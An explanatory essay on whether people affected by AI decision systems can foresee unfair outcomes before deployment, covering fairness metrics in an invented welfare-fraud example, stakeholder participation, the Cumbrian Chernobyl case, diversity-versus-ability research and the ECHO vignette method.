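# Involving affected people to anticipate unfair outcomes of AI systems before deployment

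## What are fairness harms, and who are the stakeholders?

Organisations use AI systems to help make decisions about people. Employers use them to sort job applications, welfare agencies to choose which claims to investigate, and hospitals to help diagnose patients. Some public bodies do similar work with simple scoring rules, which are formulas with a few fixed weights and no machine learning. Either kind of system can treat one group of people worse than another without anyone intending it.

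Much of the guidance on responsible AI therefore recommends involving stakeholders, meaning anyone who builds, runs or uses a system or feels its effects. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) reviewed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, the UN and Amnesty International. Of these organisations, 22 gave better anticipation of risks as a reason to involve stakeholders. The hope is that the people a system will affect can foresee problems that its builders overlook. Whether they can is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer without first defining what counts as an unfair outcome and who counts as affected.

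### Kinds of harm

A fairness harm is a loss or burden that falls more heavily on one group without good reason. People disagree about what counts as a good reason, and no definition will settle that. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to an open-source software package for measuring such harms, narrows the question by defining unfairness in terms of a system's impact on people, rather than causes or intentions. A team with no prejudice can therefore build an unfair system, for instance because it had too few data points about some group.

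In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they found into five types. One type, allocative harm, means wrongly losing a resource or an opportunity. The online catalogue *List of Harms* gives the example of a résumé screener that consistently ranks men above women. A woman with a better record than the men ranked above her can miss an interview and may never learn why.

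Quality-of-service harm means that a system works worse for some groups than for others. Speech recognition is the usual example. In research that Shelby and colleagues collected, the software got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Some speakers have to repeat themselves or change how they talk before it works for them, though nobody is denied access. This kind of harm can also become allocative, as when an employer runs video job applications through the same software.

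The remaining families are representational harms such as stereotyping, interpersonal harms such as privacy violations, and damage to society at large. They come up less in what follows, partly because they are hard to count. According to Fairlearn, its package is best suited to allocative and quality-of-service harms because these are the easiest to measure. Being harder to measure does not make the other harms less important.

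Some allocative harms fall on people who never reach the system. Shelby and colleagues describe advertisers who target housing adverts by race. Someone who never sees the advert doesn't apply, so screening software never rejects them. The Future of Privacy Forum's chart *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making* (2025) has a similar case from hiring, in which an employer filters candidates by distance from the workplace and so excludes people of colour. Distance acts here as a proxy, a variable that stands in for another, much as a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. An online-only benefit form would also exclude people without an internet connection. These harms leave little or no trace in a system's records of whom it accepted and refused.

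### Four ways to count an unfair error

An invented example shows how people measure the harms that show up in records. Suppose a city uses a model to flag welfare applications that look faulty, and an investigator examines each one it flags. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants and 100 faulty applications. The model catches 80 of the faulty applications in each group, but it also wrongly flags 90 sound applications in group A and 180 in group B.

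The model handles 1,690 of the 2,000 applications correctly, an overall accuracy of 84.5%. A city that looked only at that figure would miss that an applicant who has done everything right is twice as likely to face an investigation in group B as in group A. The four measures below all show this gap, but they differ in whom they count or in the total they divide by.

| Measure | What it asks | Group A | Group B |
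|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the whole group does the model flag? | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) |
| False positive rate | Among people with sound applications, what share does it flag? | 90 of 900 (10%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| False positive share | Among the whole group, what share does it wrongly flag? | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |
| False discovery rate | Among the people it flags, what share had sound applications? | 90 of 170 (53%) | 180 of 260 (69%) |

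Statistical parity means that the share in the top row is equal across groups. The definitions follow *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, in which the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports tested a real model of this type. Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly.

Group B does worse on all four measures here, but only because the two groups have the same base rate, meaning the same proportion of faulty applications. If 200 of group B's applications were faulty instead, and the model caught 80% of faulty applications and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones in both groups, it would catch 160 faulty applications in group B and wrongly flag 80 sound ones. The false positive rates would match at 10%, but the model would flag 24% of group B and 17% of group A, which looks unfair to B.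 Mistakes would make up 53% of its flags in group A and 33% in group B, which looks unfair to A. The false positive share would also be slightly worse for A, at 9% against 8%.

A more accurate model would not close the gap in flagged shares. Even a perfect model, which flagged every faulty application and no others, would flag 20% of group B and 10% of group A. Write *p* for the base rate, *t* for the share of faulty applications that the model catches and *f* for the false positive rate. The model flags a share *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of each group. If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the gap between the flagged shares equals (*t* − *f*) times the gap between the base rates. In the example, this is 0.7 × 0.1, or seven percentage points, which matches the gap between 17% and 24%. The gap closes only if the base rates are equal or if *t* equals *f*, but a model with *t* equal to *f* is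 useless because it flags sound and faulty applications at the same rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) analyses this conflict between statistical parity and equalized odds, which requires both *t* and *f* to match across groups. It recommends checking the base rates before relying on statistical parity.

In 2016, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong. A system can have equal error rates and equal false discovery rates across groups only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) restates this result.

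So somebody has to choose, and Fairlearn holds that mathematics can't settle the choice because the conflict comes from different ideas of what fairness is. People's preferences also tend to follow their positions. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, governments often favour measures of how reliable a model's predictions are, while civil rights groups often favour measures of which groups bear the investigations. A statistician can work out the trade-offs of each option, but it is much less obvious that a statistician should pick one. Affected people can have a view on that choice without knowing how the model works.

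The measures also differ in what a city must know to calculate them. Statistical parity requires only a list of whom the model flagged, and Bargh says many legal and professional frameworks adopt it because it is practical in this way. The false discovery rate and the false positive share require a verdict on every flagged application. The false positive rate also requires verdicts on unflagged applications, which a city won't have if it investigates only the flagged ones. None of the four measures covers people who never applied, since every denominator in the table counts only applicants.

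### Who has a stake

Kallina and colleagues cite an international standard that defines a stakeholder as anyone with a right, share, claim or interest in a system. That covers nearly everybody, so it helps to separate stakeholders by role. In the welfare example, the builders are the data scientists and engineers who make the model, whether they work for the city or for a contractor. The operator is the welfare department, which runs the model and is responsible for the results. The users are the staff who read the model's flags. The applicants are the people the decisions are about. There are also affected non-users whom the model never scores, such as the child of an applicant whose payment stops during an investigation, or a neighbour who hears about the investigation and decides not to claim.

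The people an AI system affects are not always its users. The user of a voice assistant is also the person it affects, but the welfare model is used by staff and affects applicants, so a project could interview dozens of users without meeting a single applicant. Several frameworks make this distinction explicit. NIST's *Appendix A*, a list of roles attached to the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risks, notes that affected individuals and communities do not necessarily interact with the system. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025), a proposed method for anticipating harms, divides stakeholders into active ones, who specify, build, deploy or operate a system, and passive ones, who do none of these things but may be strongly affected by it.

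"Affected people" here means those whose treatment or opportunities the system changes, whether or not they use it. They include the applicants, the child, the neighbour and the speaker whose words the voice assistant keeps getting wrong.

### Degrees of participation

Participation is any arrangement through which people outside the development team influence a system. It ranges from filling in a survey to holding a veto, and projects at both ends call themselves participatory. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) draws on nine older traditions, including workplace design and deliberative democracy, and places participation on a spectrum with four modes.

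In consultation, the weakest form of participation, people state their preferences, for instance by ranking policies that experts have drawn up, and the organisation decides alone. In the welfare example, this might be a questionnaire about which errors seem worst. Inclusion lets people deliberate about the options, though others still draw them up. Applicants might hold a series of meetings to weigh the four fairness measures against each other. In collaboration, people help to create the options, so applicants would help to draft the rules for what counts as a faulty application. In ownership, the strongest form, people shape the procedure as well as deciding the outcome, so applicants could also decide that the city should have no model.

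Delgado and colleagues mean this as a description and say that handing over ownership is not the right goal for every project. Besides the mode, they ask why participation is needed, what is up for discussion, who is involved and what form the involvement takes. A panel with a binding vote on the wording of the city's letters probably has less influence on fairness than a panel that can only advise on which data the model uses.

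Spotting harm depends a good deal on who is involved. Deliberative projects often choose participants at random to mirror the population, whereas participatory design, which has roots in labour organising, often seeks out marginalised people. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random panel of 30 has about a 55% chance of including nobody from it.

Delgado and colleagues separate two motives for participation. The normative motive is that people should have a say in what affects them, even if they foresee nothing. The instrumental motive is that people expect participation to produce a better result. The claim that participation helps to anticipate unfairness is instrumental, and an earlier workshop paper, *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), states it explicitly. Evidence about foresight can support or weaken that claim, but it does not affect the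 normative one.

Giving affected people more power may not help them foresee more harms. An applicant can name a harm in a one-hour interview as well as from a seat on a board, but the board seat matters later, when someone has to decide whether to act on the warning.

### What expert review includes

Expert review, the natural comparison for participation, is assessment by specialists. NIST describes their roles. Testers examine the assumptions behind the design and the data, then validate the model, and later check how it works inside the organisation and whether it complies with the law. Once the system is running, they track incidents and errors. Impact assessors use technical, legal and social-science expertise to evaluate accountability, harmful bias, product safety, liability and security. Domain experts contribute knowledge of the sector, which for the welfare model would mean knowledge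 of benefit law and how caseworkers apply it.

The statistical part of a fairness assessment is fairly standard. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* lists four steps: identify the types of harm, identify the groups that might suffer them, quantify the harms, and compare the figures across the groups.

The boundary with participation is a bit blurred. NIST lists members of impacted communities among the people who carry out design tasks, alongside data scientists and lawyers. An adviser who has spent twenty years helping people with their claims could plausibly fall on either side of it.

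### When a warning can come, and what kind it is

Affected people and experts can contribute at any stage of a system's development, but they can change less as the work goes on. While an organisation is choosing the problem, it can still decide not to build anything. At the design stage, the team chooses what the model should predict, which data to use, and any proxies. Fairlearn mentions the practice of using the cost of patients' care to measure how much they benefit. If one group receives less care for the same illness, a model that learns from costs will underestimate that group's needs. Someone who knows the clinics might notice this before any code is written.

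A prototype gives people something to try out, but Kallina and colleagues note that the team has usually fixed the main objective and features by then, so comments tend to lead to small changes such as a clearer screen. A pilot runs the system on real cases at a limited scale, and deployment puts it into regular use. Late changes are hard because organisations have already committed their resources, according to Tantalaki and colleagues. NIST's *Audience* (2023), part of the same risk framework, which the agency is now revising, states that risk management ideally starts at the planning stage.

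The stages also limit what can be known about a harm. Anticipating a harm means describing in advance how a system could plausibly hurt someone. Tantalaki and colleagues take from the study of anticipatory governance the idea that the aim is to explore plausible impacts, not to predict them with certainty. An anticipated harm is therefore a hypothesis that may be wrong. Detecting a harm means finding it in records of what the system did. The earliest records come from running a model on past cases, better ones come from a pilot, and the best come from real use.

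People still have to anticipate harms before they can detect them. In Fairlearn's four steps, measurement starts only after someone has named the harms and the groups. If nobody thinks to compare parents with non-parents, the software will not report a gap between them, and often the organisation doesn't hold data on the group. Anticipating a harm also doesn't reveal its size. An applicant may rightly suspect that the welfare model will wrongly flag people like her more often than others, but she can't know whether the false positive rates will be 10% and 20% or 10% and 11%.

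Detecting unfair outcomes reliably takes time. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment agency's system, used five years of real decisions to trace disparities through the whole recruitment process. It found few comparable evaluations of systems in public use. Such an audit can establish what happened to each group more confidently than any workshop could, but only after five years of jobseekers have been through the system.

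## Why might affected people foresee harms that experts miss?

Advocates usually argue for participation in general terms. For example, in *AI Needs Inclusive Stakeholder Engagement Now More Than Ever*, the non-profit Partnership on AI argues that developers' own experiences and unconscious biases influence what they build. Involving a wider range of people should therefore help a team foresee harms.

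That argument contains at least four claims, any of which could be true without the others. Affected people may know things that experts don't. A varied group may notice more than a uniform one. Outsiders may speak more freely because they have no stake in the launch. People who join early can speak up while the design can still change. These claims don't all favour the same kind of participant.

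### Local knowledge

The best-known case for local knowledge comes from sheep farming. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible, but on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep from the area. The scientists expected the ban to last three weeks. Instead the government extended it indefinitely, and about 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions when Wynne (1992), in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, reported on interviews with the farmers.

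The farmers knew how hill farming worked, and the scientists got it wrong several times. In one experiment, the scientists tested whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on the ground would reduce contamination. They fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of it. The farmers objected that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later abandoned the trial for that reason.

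Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but the farmers knew there was far too little of it. One said it would "be reduced to a desert in days", and overgrazing would also harm the next year's lambs. Another official expected contamination to fall once the sheep were eating imported feed such as straw, but the farmer who told Wynne about this had never heard of a sheep that would eat straw.

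The scientists' most damaging mistake, however, was to base their forecast on clay soils, which lock caesium away from plants. The Cumbrian hills have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so plants kept taking it up and lambs kept eating it. Nothing in the interviews suggests that a farmer foresaw this. The mistake became apparent over the next two years, as scientists looked for the reason contamination stayed high. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known all along and had warned the government, but that its advisory bodies thought like physicists and ignored them. If so, the government needed advice from ecologists, and asking more farmers would not have prevented the mistake.

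Wynne was studying how people come to trust or distrust science, and didn't count how many of the farmers' predictions came true. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review of a book that includes the study, points out that the researchers interviewed local people after the problem arose. People probably remember the warnings that came true better than the ones that didn't. So affected people can know things that experts don't, but the case doesn't show how often they do.

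Something similar could plausibly happen with the welfare model. Applicants may know that people who work irregular shifts often can't produce a full set of payslips. A data scientist who treats a missing payslip as a sign of fraud may never have met anyone in that position.

### More viewpoints

A simple calculation shows how much people with different experience might add. Suppose each reviewer notices a particular harm with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* reviewers miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.02 for engineers and 0.3 for affected people, ten engineers have an 18% chance of catching the harm, while three affected people have a 66% chance. It would take 53 engineers to match those three people, and no number of engineers would be enough if their *p* were zero.

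These values of *p* are invented, and real ones can only come from experiments. But the formula is useful for comparing panels. Suppose there is a second harm, visible only in data, that engineers notice with probability 0.3 and affected people never notice.

| Panel of ten | Chance of noticing the harm visible in daily life | Chance of noticing the harm visible only in data |
|---|---|---|
| Ten engineers | 18% | 97% |
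| Seven engineers and three affected people | 70% | 92% |
| Ten affected people | 97% | 0% |

Replacing three engineers with three affected people adds 52 percentage points in one column and subtracts five in the other. The drop is small because the last few engineers mostly notice what their colleagues have already noticed. The same overlap is a reason not to fill a panel entirely with affected people.

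The formula overstates the gain if reviewers tend to miss the same harms. Suppose every affected person has a 0.6 probability of noticing each harm in one half of the total, and all of them miss the other half. The average probability is still 0.3, but three people would find 47% of harms instead of 66%, and no panel could find more than 50%. If a city recruits three people through the same charity, they may well miss the same harms.

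More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If ten reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of naming a harm that would never happen, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them names it. Somebody then has to decide which warnings to believe. *The more the merrier?* (2018) found that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems where it is hard to demonstrate that an answer is right. It is often hard to demonstrate that a warning about an AI system is right before anyone has used the system.

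### Does diversity beat ability?

People sometimes make a stronger claim, that a diverse group will outperform a group of experts. They often cite Hong and Page (2004), who present a simulation and a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

In the simulation, 2,000 points lie on a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and the aim is to find a point with a high value. Each "problem solver" is a search rule made of three different numbers from a range such as 1 to 12. The rule (1, 4, 11) checks the point 1 step ahead, then 4, then 11, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. In a group, each rule starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when no rule can improve on the result.

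Hong and Page compared the ten rules that did best on their own with ten rules picked at random. Over 50 trials, the best ten averaged 92.56 and the random ten 94.53. The best rules were similar, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

The theorem has four main conditions. No problem solver ever makes a solution worse, and none always finds the best one. For every solution short of the best, at least one problem solver can improve on it. Exactly one problem solver has the highest average score. Under these conditions, Hong and Page show that for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals from a larger random draw.

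The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both parts in 2014. Her paper *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* argues that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem also needs the condition that no two solutions have the same value. Without it, a problem solver could satisfy the third condition by moving to an equally good solution.

Thompson explains the corrected proof with a die whose six faces stand for six different problem solvers. If you roll it fifty times, the group you get almost certainly includes all six, who together always find the best solution. If you roll it 10,000 times and keep only the best fifty results, you almost certainly get fifty copies of the single best problem solver, who achieve no more than one copy would. The mixed group does better because it includes every problem solver. But a city can't hire copies of its best data scientist, and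 ten real experts would not all do exactly the same thing.

Thompson's objection to the simulation has held up less well. She found that groups with the greatest possible diversity, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than typical random groups, and concluded that randomness rather than diversity explained the random groups' success. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) report in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. They also reran the simulation on 1,000 random rings, and the random group beat the best individuals on 97.6% of them.

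However, Grim and colleagues found a different weakness, which is that the values are random, so a rule that does well on one ring has no advantage on the next. The "best" rules are just the luckiest, whereas a real expert can carry skill from one problem to another. When the researchers gave neighbouring points similar values, so that skill did carry over, groups of experts usually won. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that models of this kind can't reliably show when.

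The theorem is weak support for consulting affected people in any case. Its third condition assumes that somebody can always see an improvement, so *p* is never zero for everyone, but a city would want to find out whether anyone can see the problem. Hong and Page also use "diversity" to mean differences in how people think about and search for solutions. A panel with one member from each ethnic group may still include nobody who has been through a welfare investigation. They also warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust.

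### Independence from the wish to launch

Noticing a harm helps only if the person who notices it speaks up. Suppose an engineer has a 20% chance of noticing a problem but, with a deadline close, would mention it only one time in ten. Then *p* in the formula is 0.02, the figure used earlier, even though the engineer is fairly perceptive. Someone whose job doesn't depend on the launch has less reason to keep quiet. The same is true of an outside auditor, so this is an argument for involving outsiders in general.

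The Cumbrian farmers used their independence to question the Ministry of Agriculture's claim that there was no significant contamination before Chernobyl. They asked for the earlier measurements from the hilltops, which was a good technical question that took no training in radiochemistry to ask. According to Wynne, the ministry referred them first to a document with only later data, and then to older data from the lowland coast. The farmers never got the hilltop figures.

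But the farmers had ties to the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, which employed about 5,000 people, including their relatives and neighbours. Many farmers privately suspected that some of the contamination came from Sellafield but refused to say so in media interviews. An applicant who depends on the welfare department for income might be just as careful at a meeting the department organises. They might speak more frankly in a confidential interview with someone from outside the department.

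Organisers can also narrow what people are free to object to. For a 2021 workshop paper, Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners who had worked on participatory AI. Project leaders usually decided who counted as a stakeholder and what role each played. Several interviewees from the public sector said that legislation required a risk assessment tool, so participants could discuss how to use it but not whether to. Some projects replaced the affected people altogether, such as one on educational AI that asked teachers to imagine they were children.

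People with no stake in the launch can still be biased. An applicant who has waited months for a decision may favor any system that seems likely to speed it up, even one that treats other applicants worse.

### Timing

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to most new technologies. Early on, a technology is easy to change but its effects are hard to foresee. Once the effects are clear, people have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Early participation is supposed to bring in people who can foresee more of the effects while the technology is still easy to change.

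At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan said that involving community members early significantly increases the chance of anticipating harms. Gloria Washington of Howard University observed that organisations often involve such people only after something has hurt them. Both spoke from experience and gave no figures.

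Dillahunt may be partly right, because many AI systems take over work that staff already do, and the people affected by that work know what it is like now. A welfare applicant can describe how long payments stop during an investigation, or what happens when rent falls due in the meantime. Even before anyone has designed a model, this knowledge helps a city work out how being wrongly flagged for investigation would harm someone. It is much less useful for predicting whom a new model will wrongly flag. If a system does something no caseworker has ever done, past experience may be little help in predicting either the harm or who will suffer it.

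### What affected people are likely to miss

One person's experience is a poor guide to a statistical disparity. In the original welfare example, the model wrongly flags 10% of sound applications in group A and 20% in group B. Suppose one person from each group has ten friends in their own group with sound applications. If the errors fall at random, there is a 38% chance that the person in group B knows no more wrongly flagged friends than the person in group A does. To detect the gap at the usual statistical standards of 5% significance and 80% power, an analyst would need about 200 sound applications from each group. If the rates were 10% and 11%, the analyst would need nearly 15,000 from each.

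Data scientists can't see such a gap by intuition either, but they can look for it by running the model on past cases.

Participants may also fear a repeat of the last scandal and overlook a different kind of harm. When Wynne's team asked farmers why they blamed Sellafield, many talked about a reactor fire there in 1957 and the secrecy that followed it. Scientists insisted that the caesium had come from Chernobyl, because the ratio between its two isotopes was typical of fresh fallout. They later admitted that only about half of it came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests.

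So the farmers were closer to the truth than the scientists had admitted. Their memory of 1957 gave them good reason to doubt official assurances, but they could not learn anything about peat from it. Similarly, applicants who remember one scandal over ethnic profiling may look hard for another and never ask how the model treats parents.

Affected people can also have prejudices against one another. A panel of long-standing residents might believe that newcomers often cheat, and see nothing wrong with a model that flags newcomers more often. Adding residents with the same opinion would not help, and could make matters worse, because the city could then say that affected people had approved the model.

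### What earlier environmental projects found

American agencies consulted the public about landfills, rivers and forests long before anyone considered doing so for AI. In *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*, the working paper behind a 2002 journal article, Beierle (2000) tried to measure whether this consultation produced better decisions. Researchers screened more than 1,800 case studies and kept 239, all from the United States since 1970. They coded over 100 attributes of each case, mostly as low, medium or high, and left out scores that were only informed guesses. To keep the coding consistent, pairs of researchers practised on the same cases until they agreed about two-thirds of the time.

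Of the 172 cases with enough information to score the quality of the outcome, 117 scored high, 24 medium and 31 low. The criterion closest to foresight was whether participants added information that would otherwise have been missing. They did so in 49 cases and failed to in nine. In one of the most successful projects, a citizens' task force helped plan the clean-up of a nuclear weapons site at Fernald, Ohio, and the Department of Energy credited it with saving taxpayers over $2 billion.

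The count of 49 to nine is not a success rate, because a case study is more likely to mention information that participants supplied than information they could have supplied but didn't. There was also no control group, so the coders compared each decision with whatever alternative the participants or the case's author had in mind. Of the 172 outcome scores, 72 rest on a single criterion. Beierle checked for bias in several ways and found little sign of it, but checks on published cases cannot cover projects that nobody wrote up.

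The participants also tended to have technical or other relevant expertise. Of the 112 cases with information about their training, only 17 involved people with little of it. Negotiations and mediations did best, with 38 of 47 scoring high, compared with about half of the public meetings. The negotiators were typically professional representatives of interest groups. These results are encouraging for long, well-funded talks between informed people, but much less informative about an evening workshop with welfare applicants.

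None of Beierle's criteria measured fairness between groups, either. One of them, joint gains, was whether some participants had become better off without any becoming worse off. A deal could meet that criterion even if it left everyone who did not take part worse off.

Good advice didn't always lead to action. Beierle cites research on environmental mediation that found a gap between what the parties agreed to do and what was done. In an earlier study of planning around the Great Lakes, he found no consistent link between good participation and implementation.

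The National Research Council, a US advisory body, later took up the same question at the request of three federal agencies. Its report, *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008), examines whether participation achieves the desired outcomes, and under what conditions. The Council's main conclusion, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*, was that participation improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions "when done well". The Council also cautioned that participation done poorly "has done more harm than good", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Research Council* (2008).

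That condition matters because an evaluator who already knows that a decision turned out well may be inclined to think well of the process behind it. This makes the finding hard to use as a forecast for any particular project. The finding also doesn't show that participants are better than experts at spotting harms.

### A testable prediction

Together, the mechanisms and objections suggest that affected people are good at foreseeing harms that are visible in daily life, such as an online form that shuts out people without internet access or a stopped payment that leads to eviction. They are probably bad at foreseeing harms that show up only in aggregate data, such as a small gap in false positive rates, or that come from technical inputs, such as the scientists' assumption about soil.

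Earlier research on group decisions loosely supports this. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that diversity matters more than ability when a group has to estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for hard technical problems.

Some harms are easier to foresee when affected people and experts combine what they know. Local residents may know better than the engineers who lives in each postcode, but they can't object to a model using postcodes unless the team tells them that it does. How well participants foresee harms from technical inputs therefore probably depends on how much the organisation tells them.

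To test the prediction, researchers could give affected people and experts the same description of a system before deployment and ask each group separately to list possible harms. Someone who hasn't seen the lists would have to decide which kinds of harm count as visible in daily life, so that the answers don't influence the definition. Once the system was running, the researchers could compare the lists with the harms that occurred and count the false alarms. The prediction would be wrong if affected people regularly named disparities that aren't visible in daily life, or if they regularly missed obstacles that people like them ran into within weeks of the launch.

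## How can people judge a system that has not been built?

Before anyone has built a system, people can only judge a description of it. They have to guess at what a vague description leaves out, but a detailed one can steer them towards the answers the organisers expect. The methods in use differ mainly in how much information participants receive and in who the participants are.

### Recruitment, pay and briefing

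Organisers usually begin by listing who has a stake in the system. In ECHO, Tantalaki and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model, to do this. They showed it an example list for loan applications and asked for similar lists for disease diagnosis and hiring. The model suggested too many roles, so the researchers cut each list to four. For hiring they kept the applicant, marginalised groups of applicants, the developer and the company. This list leaves out the recruiter who would use the system and the applicant's family.

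They then recruited 251 students from two European universities, most of them computer scientists aged 18 to 25, and asked them to imagine themselves in these roles. Students may know what it is like to apply for a job or be a patient, but few have developed a diagnostic system or run a hospital.

It takes more work to reach people who have good reason to distrust institutions. For *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people about an algorithm that a US county uses to allocate housing. Four worked for the county, five worked for non-profit services, and twelve were or had been homeless. The researchers recruited these twelve through county workers and service providers who already knew them. This helps with trust, but it can't reach people who avoid services altogether, and one of the study's main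 findings was about those people.

Kuo and colleagues paid each participant $60 for a session that lasted 108 minutes on average, or about $33 an hour. Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, paid $9.67 an hour for an online survey with a median length of 25 minutes, so a typical participant earned about $4. For longer projects, pay may matter less than expenses. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, report on workshops in Montréal where one participant said monthly meetings were feasible only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

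Participants also need to know enough to say something useful. Everyone in ECHO attended a one-hour lecture on bias and harm. The lecture probably made their answers more consistent, but it also introduced the ideas the questionnaire would ask about. Kuo and colleagues asked for people's own ideas first, then told them what the county had chosen. They also met participants one at a time so people could speak freely. The interviewer passed on selected anonymous comments from earlier sessions to keep some exchange between the groups.

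### Vignettes and ethical matrices

ECHO, which first appeared in December 2025, uses short invented situations, called vignettes, to draw out people's judgements. Each vignette contains a known source of bias, such as unrepresentative data. A team often knows which of these mistakes it risks making long before it knows how the system will behave. If each mistake tends to lead to particular harms, the team can anticipate those harms.

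One vignette describes a company that trains a system to screen applicants for a sales job. The training data come from past employees, most of them men from elite universities who worked in city branches. The system often rejects women, people from smaller towns and graduates of less well-known universities, even if they have the right skills. Participants imagined applying for the job and chose up to two harms from a list based on Shelby and colleagues' catalogue. They also answered a separate question about harms to the applicant's social group, such as stereotyping.

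Five sources of bias, two domains and four stakeholders made 40 combinations. ChatGPT drafted the vignettes and the researchers refined them. Each student judged two vignettes, and ChatGPT judged all of them. In the hiring domain, each combination received 14 to 19 answers. The researchers recorded a harm if at least half of the answers named it. If no harm reached half, they kept the most common one and any within five percentage points of it.

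The table gives the harm that respondents chose most often for the patient and for the job applicant.

| Source of bias | What goes wrong | Patient | Job applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | The training data leave out or under-represent some groups | Worse health or well-being (60%) | Lost opportunity (58%) |
| Measurement | A proxy is a poor measure of the real quantity | Worse health or well-being (63%) | Lost opportunity (72%) |
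| Algorithmic | The model's design suits some groups worse than others | Worse health or well-being (80%) | Lost service or benefit (47%) |
| Evaluation | The team tests the system on unrepresentative cases | Worse health or well-being, lost opportunity (both 56%) | Lost opportunity (72%) |
| Deployment | Staff use the system for something it wasn't designed to do | Worse health or well-being (47%) | Lost opportunity (44%) |

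Bad diagnoses harm health and bad hiring systems cost people jobs, as one would expect. Respondents' answers about social groups varied more. For patients, 79% of respondents linked poor proxies to stereotyping. For applicants, 56% linked unrepresentative testing to "reifying categories", or treating a social category as if it were fixed and natural.

Tantalaki and colleagues arrange these answers in an ethical matrix, a table with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each source of bias. Ethicists originally developed such tables to assess biotechnology in food production. ECHO produces two matrices for each domain. One lists the harms people chose most often, and the other also marks harms they chose unusually often for one source of bias compared with the others.

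The most serious weakness of these links as evidence of foresight is that the vignettes reveal much of the answer. Participants read in the sales vignette that the system rejects qualified people, so ticking "lost opportunity" shows that they understood the text, but not necessarily that they foresaw anything. A harder test would be to describe only the training data and ask participants what might happen.

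Each domain also has just one scenario for each source of bias. In the scenario for deployment bias in diagnosis, a chatbot built to assist therapists ends up deciding alone who gets therapy. Among respondents who imagined being the patient, 42% chose alienation. That may be because people dislike confiding in a chatbot, in which case the result is weak evidence about other systems that staff misuse.

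The statistics are also fairly weak. Nine harms and five sources of bias make 45 possible links for each stakeholder, and the researchers marked those with *p* below about 0.10. By a rough calculation, about two links per stakeholder would meet that threshold by chance. Seven met it for job applicants, so some of the pattern is probably real, but it is hard to tell which part. One marked link, between unrepresentative data and violence against developers, rests on about two answers out of 17.

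Asking people what a bias would cause shows only what they believe it would cause. The current version of the paper is therefore more accurate in calling the links between biases and harms perceived and exploratory. An earlier version took the links as evidence that certain biases tend to lead to certain harms, because the questions asked what the bias would cause.

Tantalaki and colleagues pooled the students' and ChatGPT's answers and treated comparing them as outside the study's scope, so ECHO doesn't show whether the two identified different harms. ChatGPT contributed only one vote per combination, enough to move a percentage by about five to seven points. It probably had more influence through drafting the vignettes and suggesting the stakeholders than through its votes.

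### A matrix for an invented hiring tool

An ethical matrix can still be a good way to organise a discussion. Suppose a supermarket chain plans a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs by how likely they are to stay for a year. The team wants to train it on past employees, few of whom were over 50, and to treat gaps in work history as a sign that an applicant will leave. Somebody also points out that managers might start using the scores to assign the best shifts.

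| Stakeholder | Few past employees over 50 (representation) | Gaps in work history lower the score (measurement) | Managers use the scores to assign shifts (deployment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant aged 55 | Ranks too low and misses an interview | A redundancy years ago still counts against them | Gets worse shifts if hired |
| Applicant who left work to care for a parent | No obvious harm | Misses an interview, though the reason for the gap has passed | Gets worse shifts because of the old gap |
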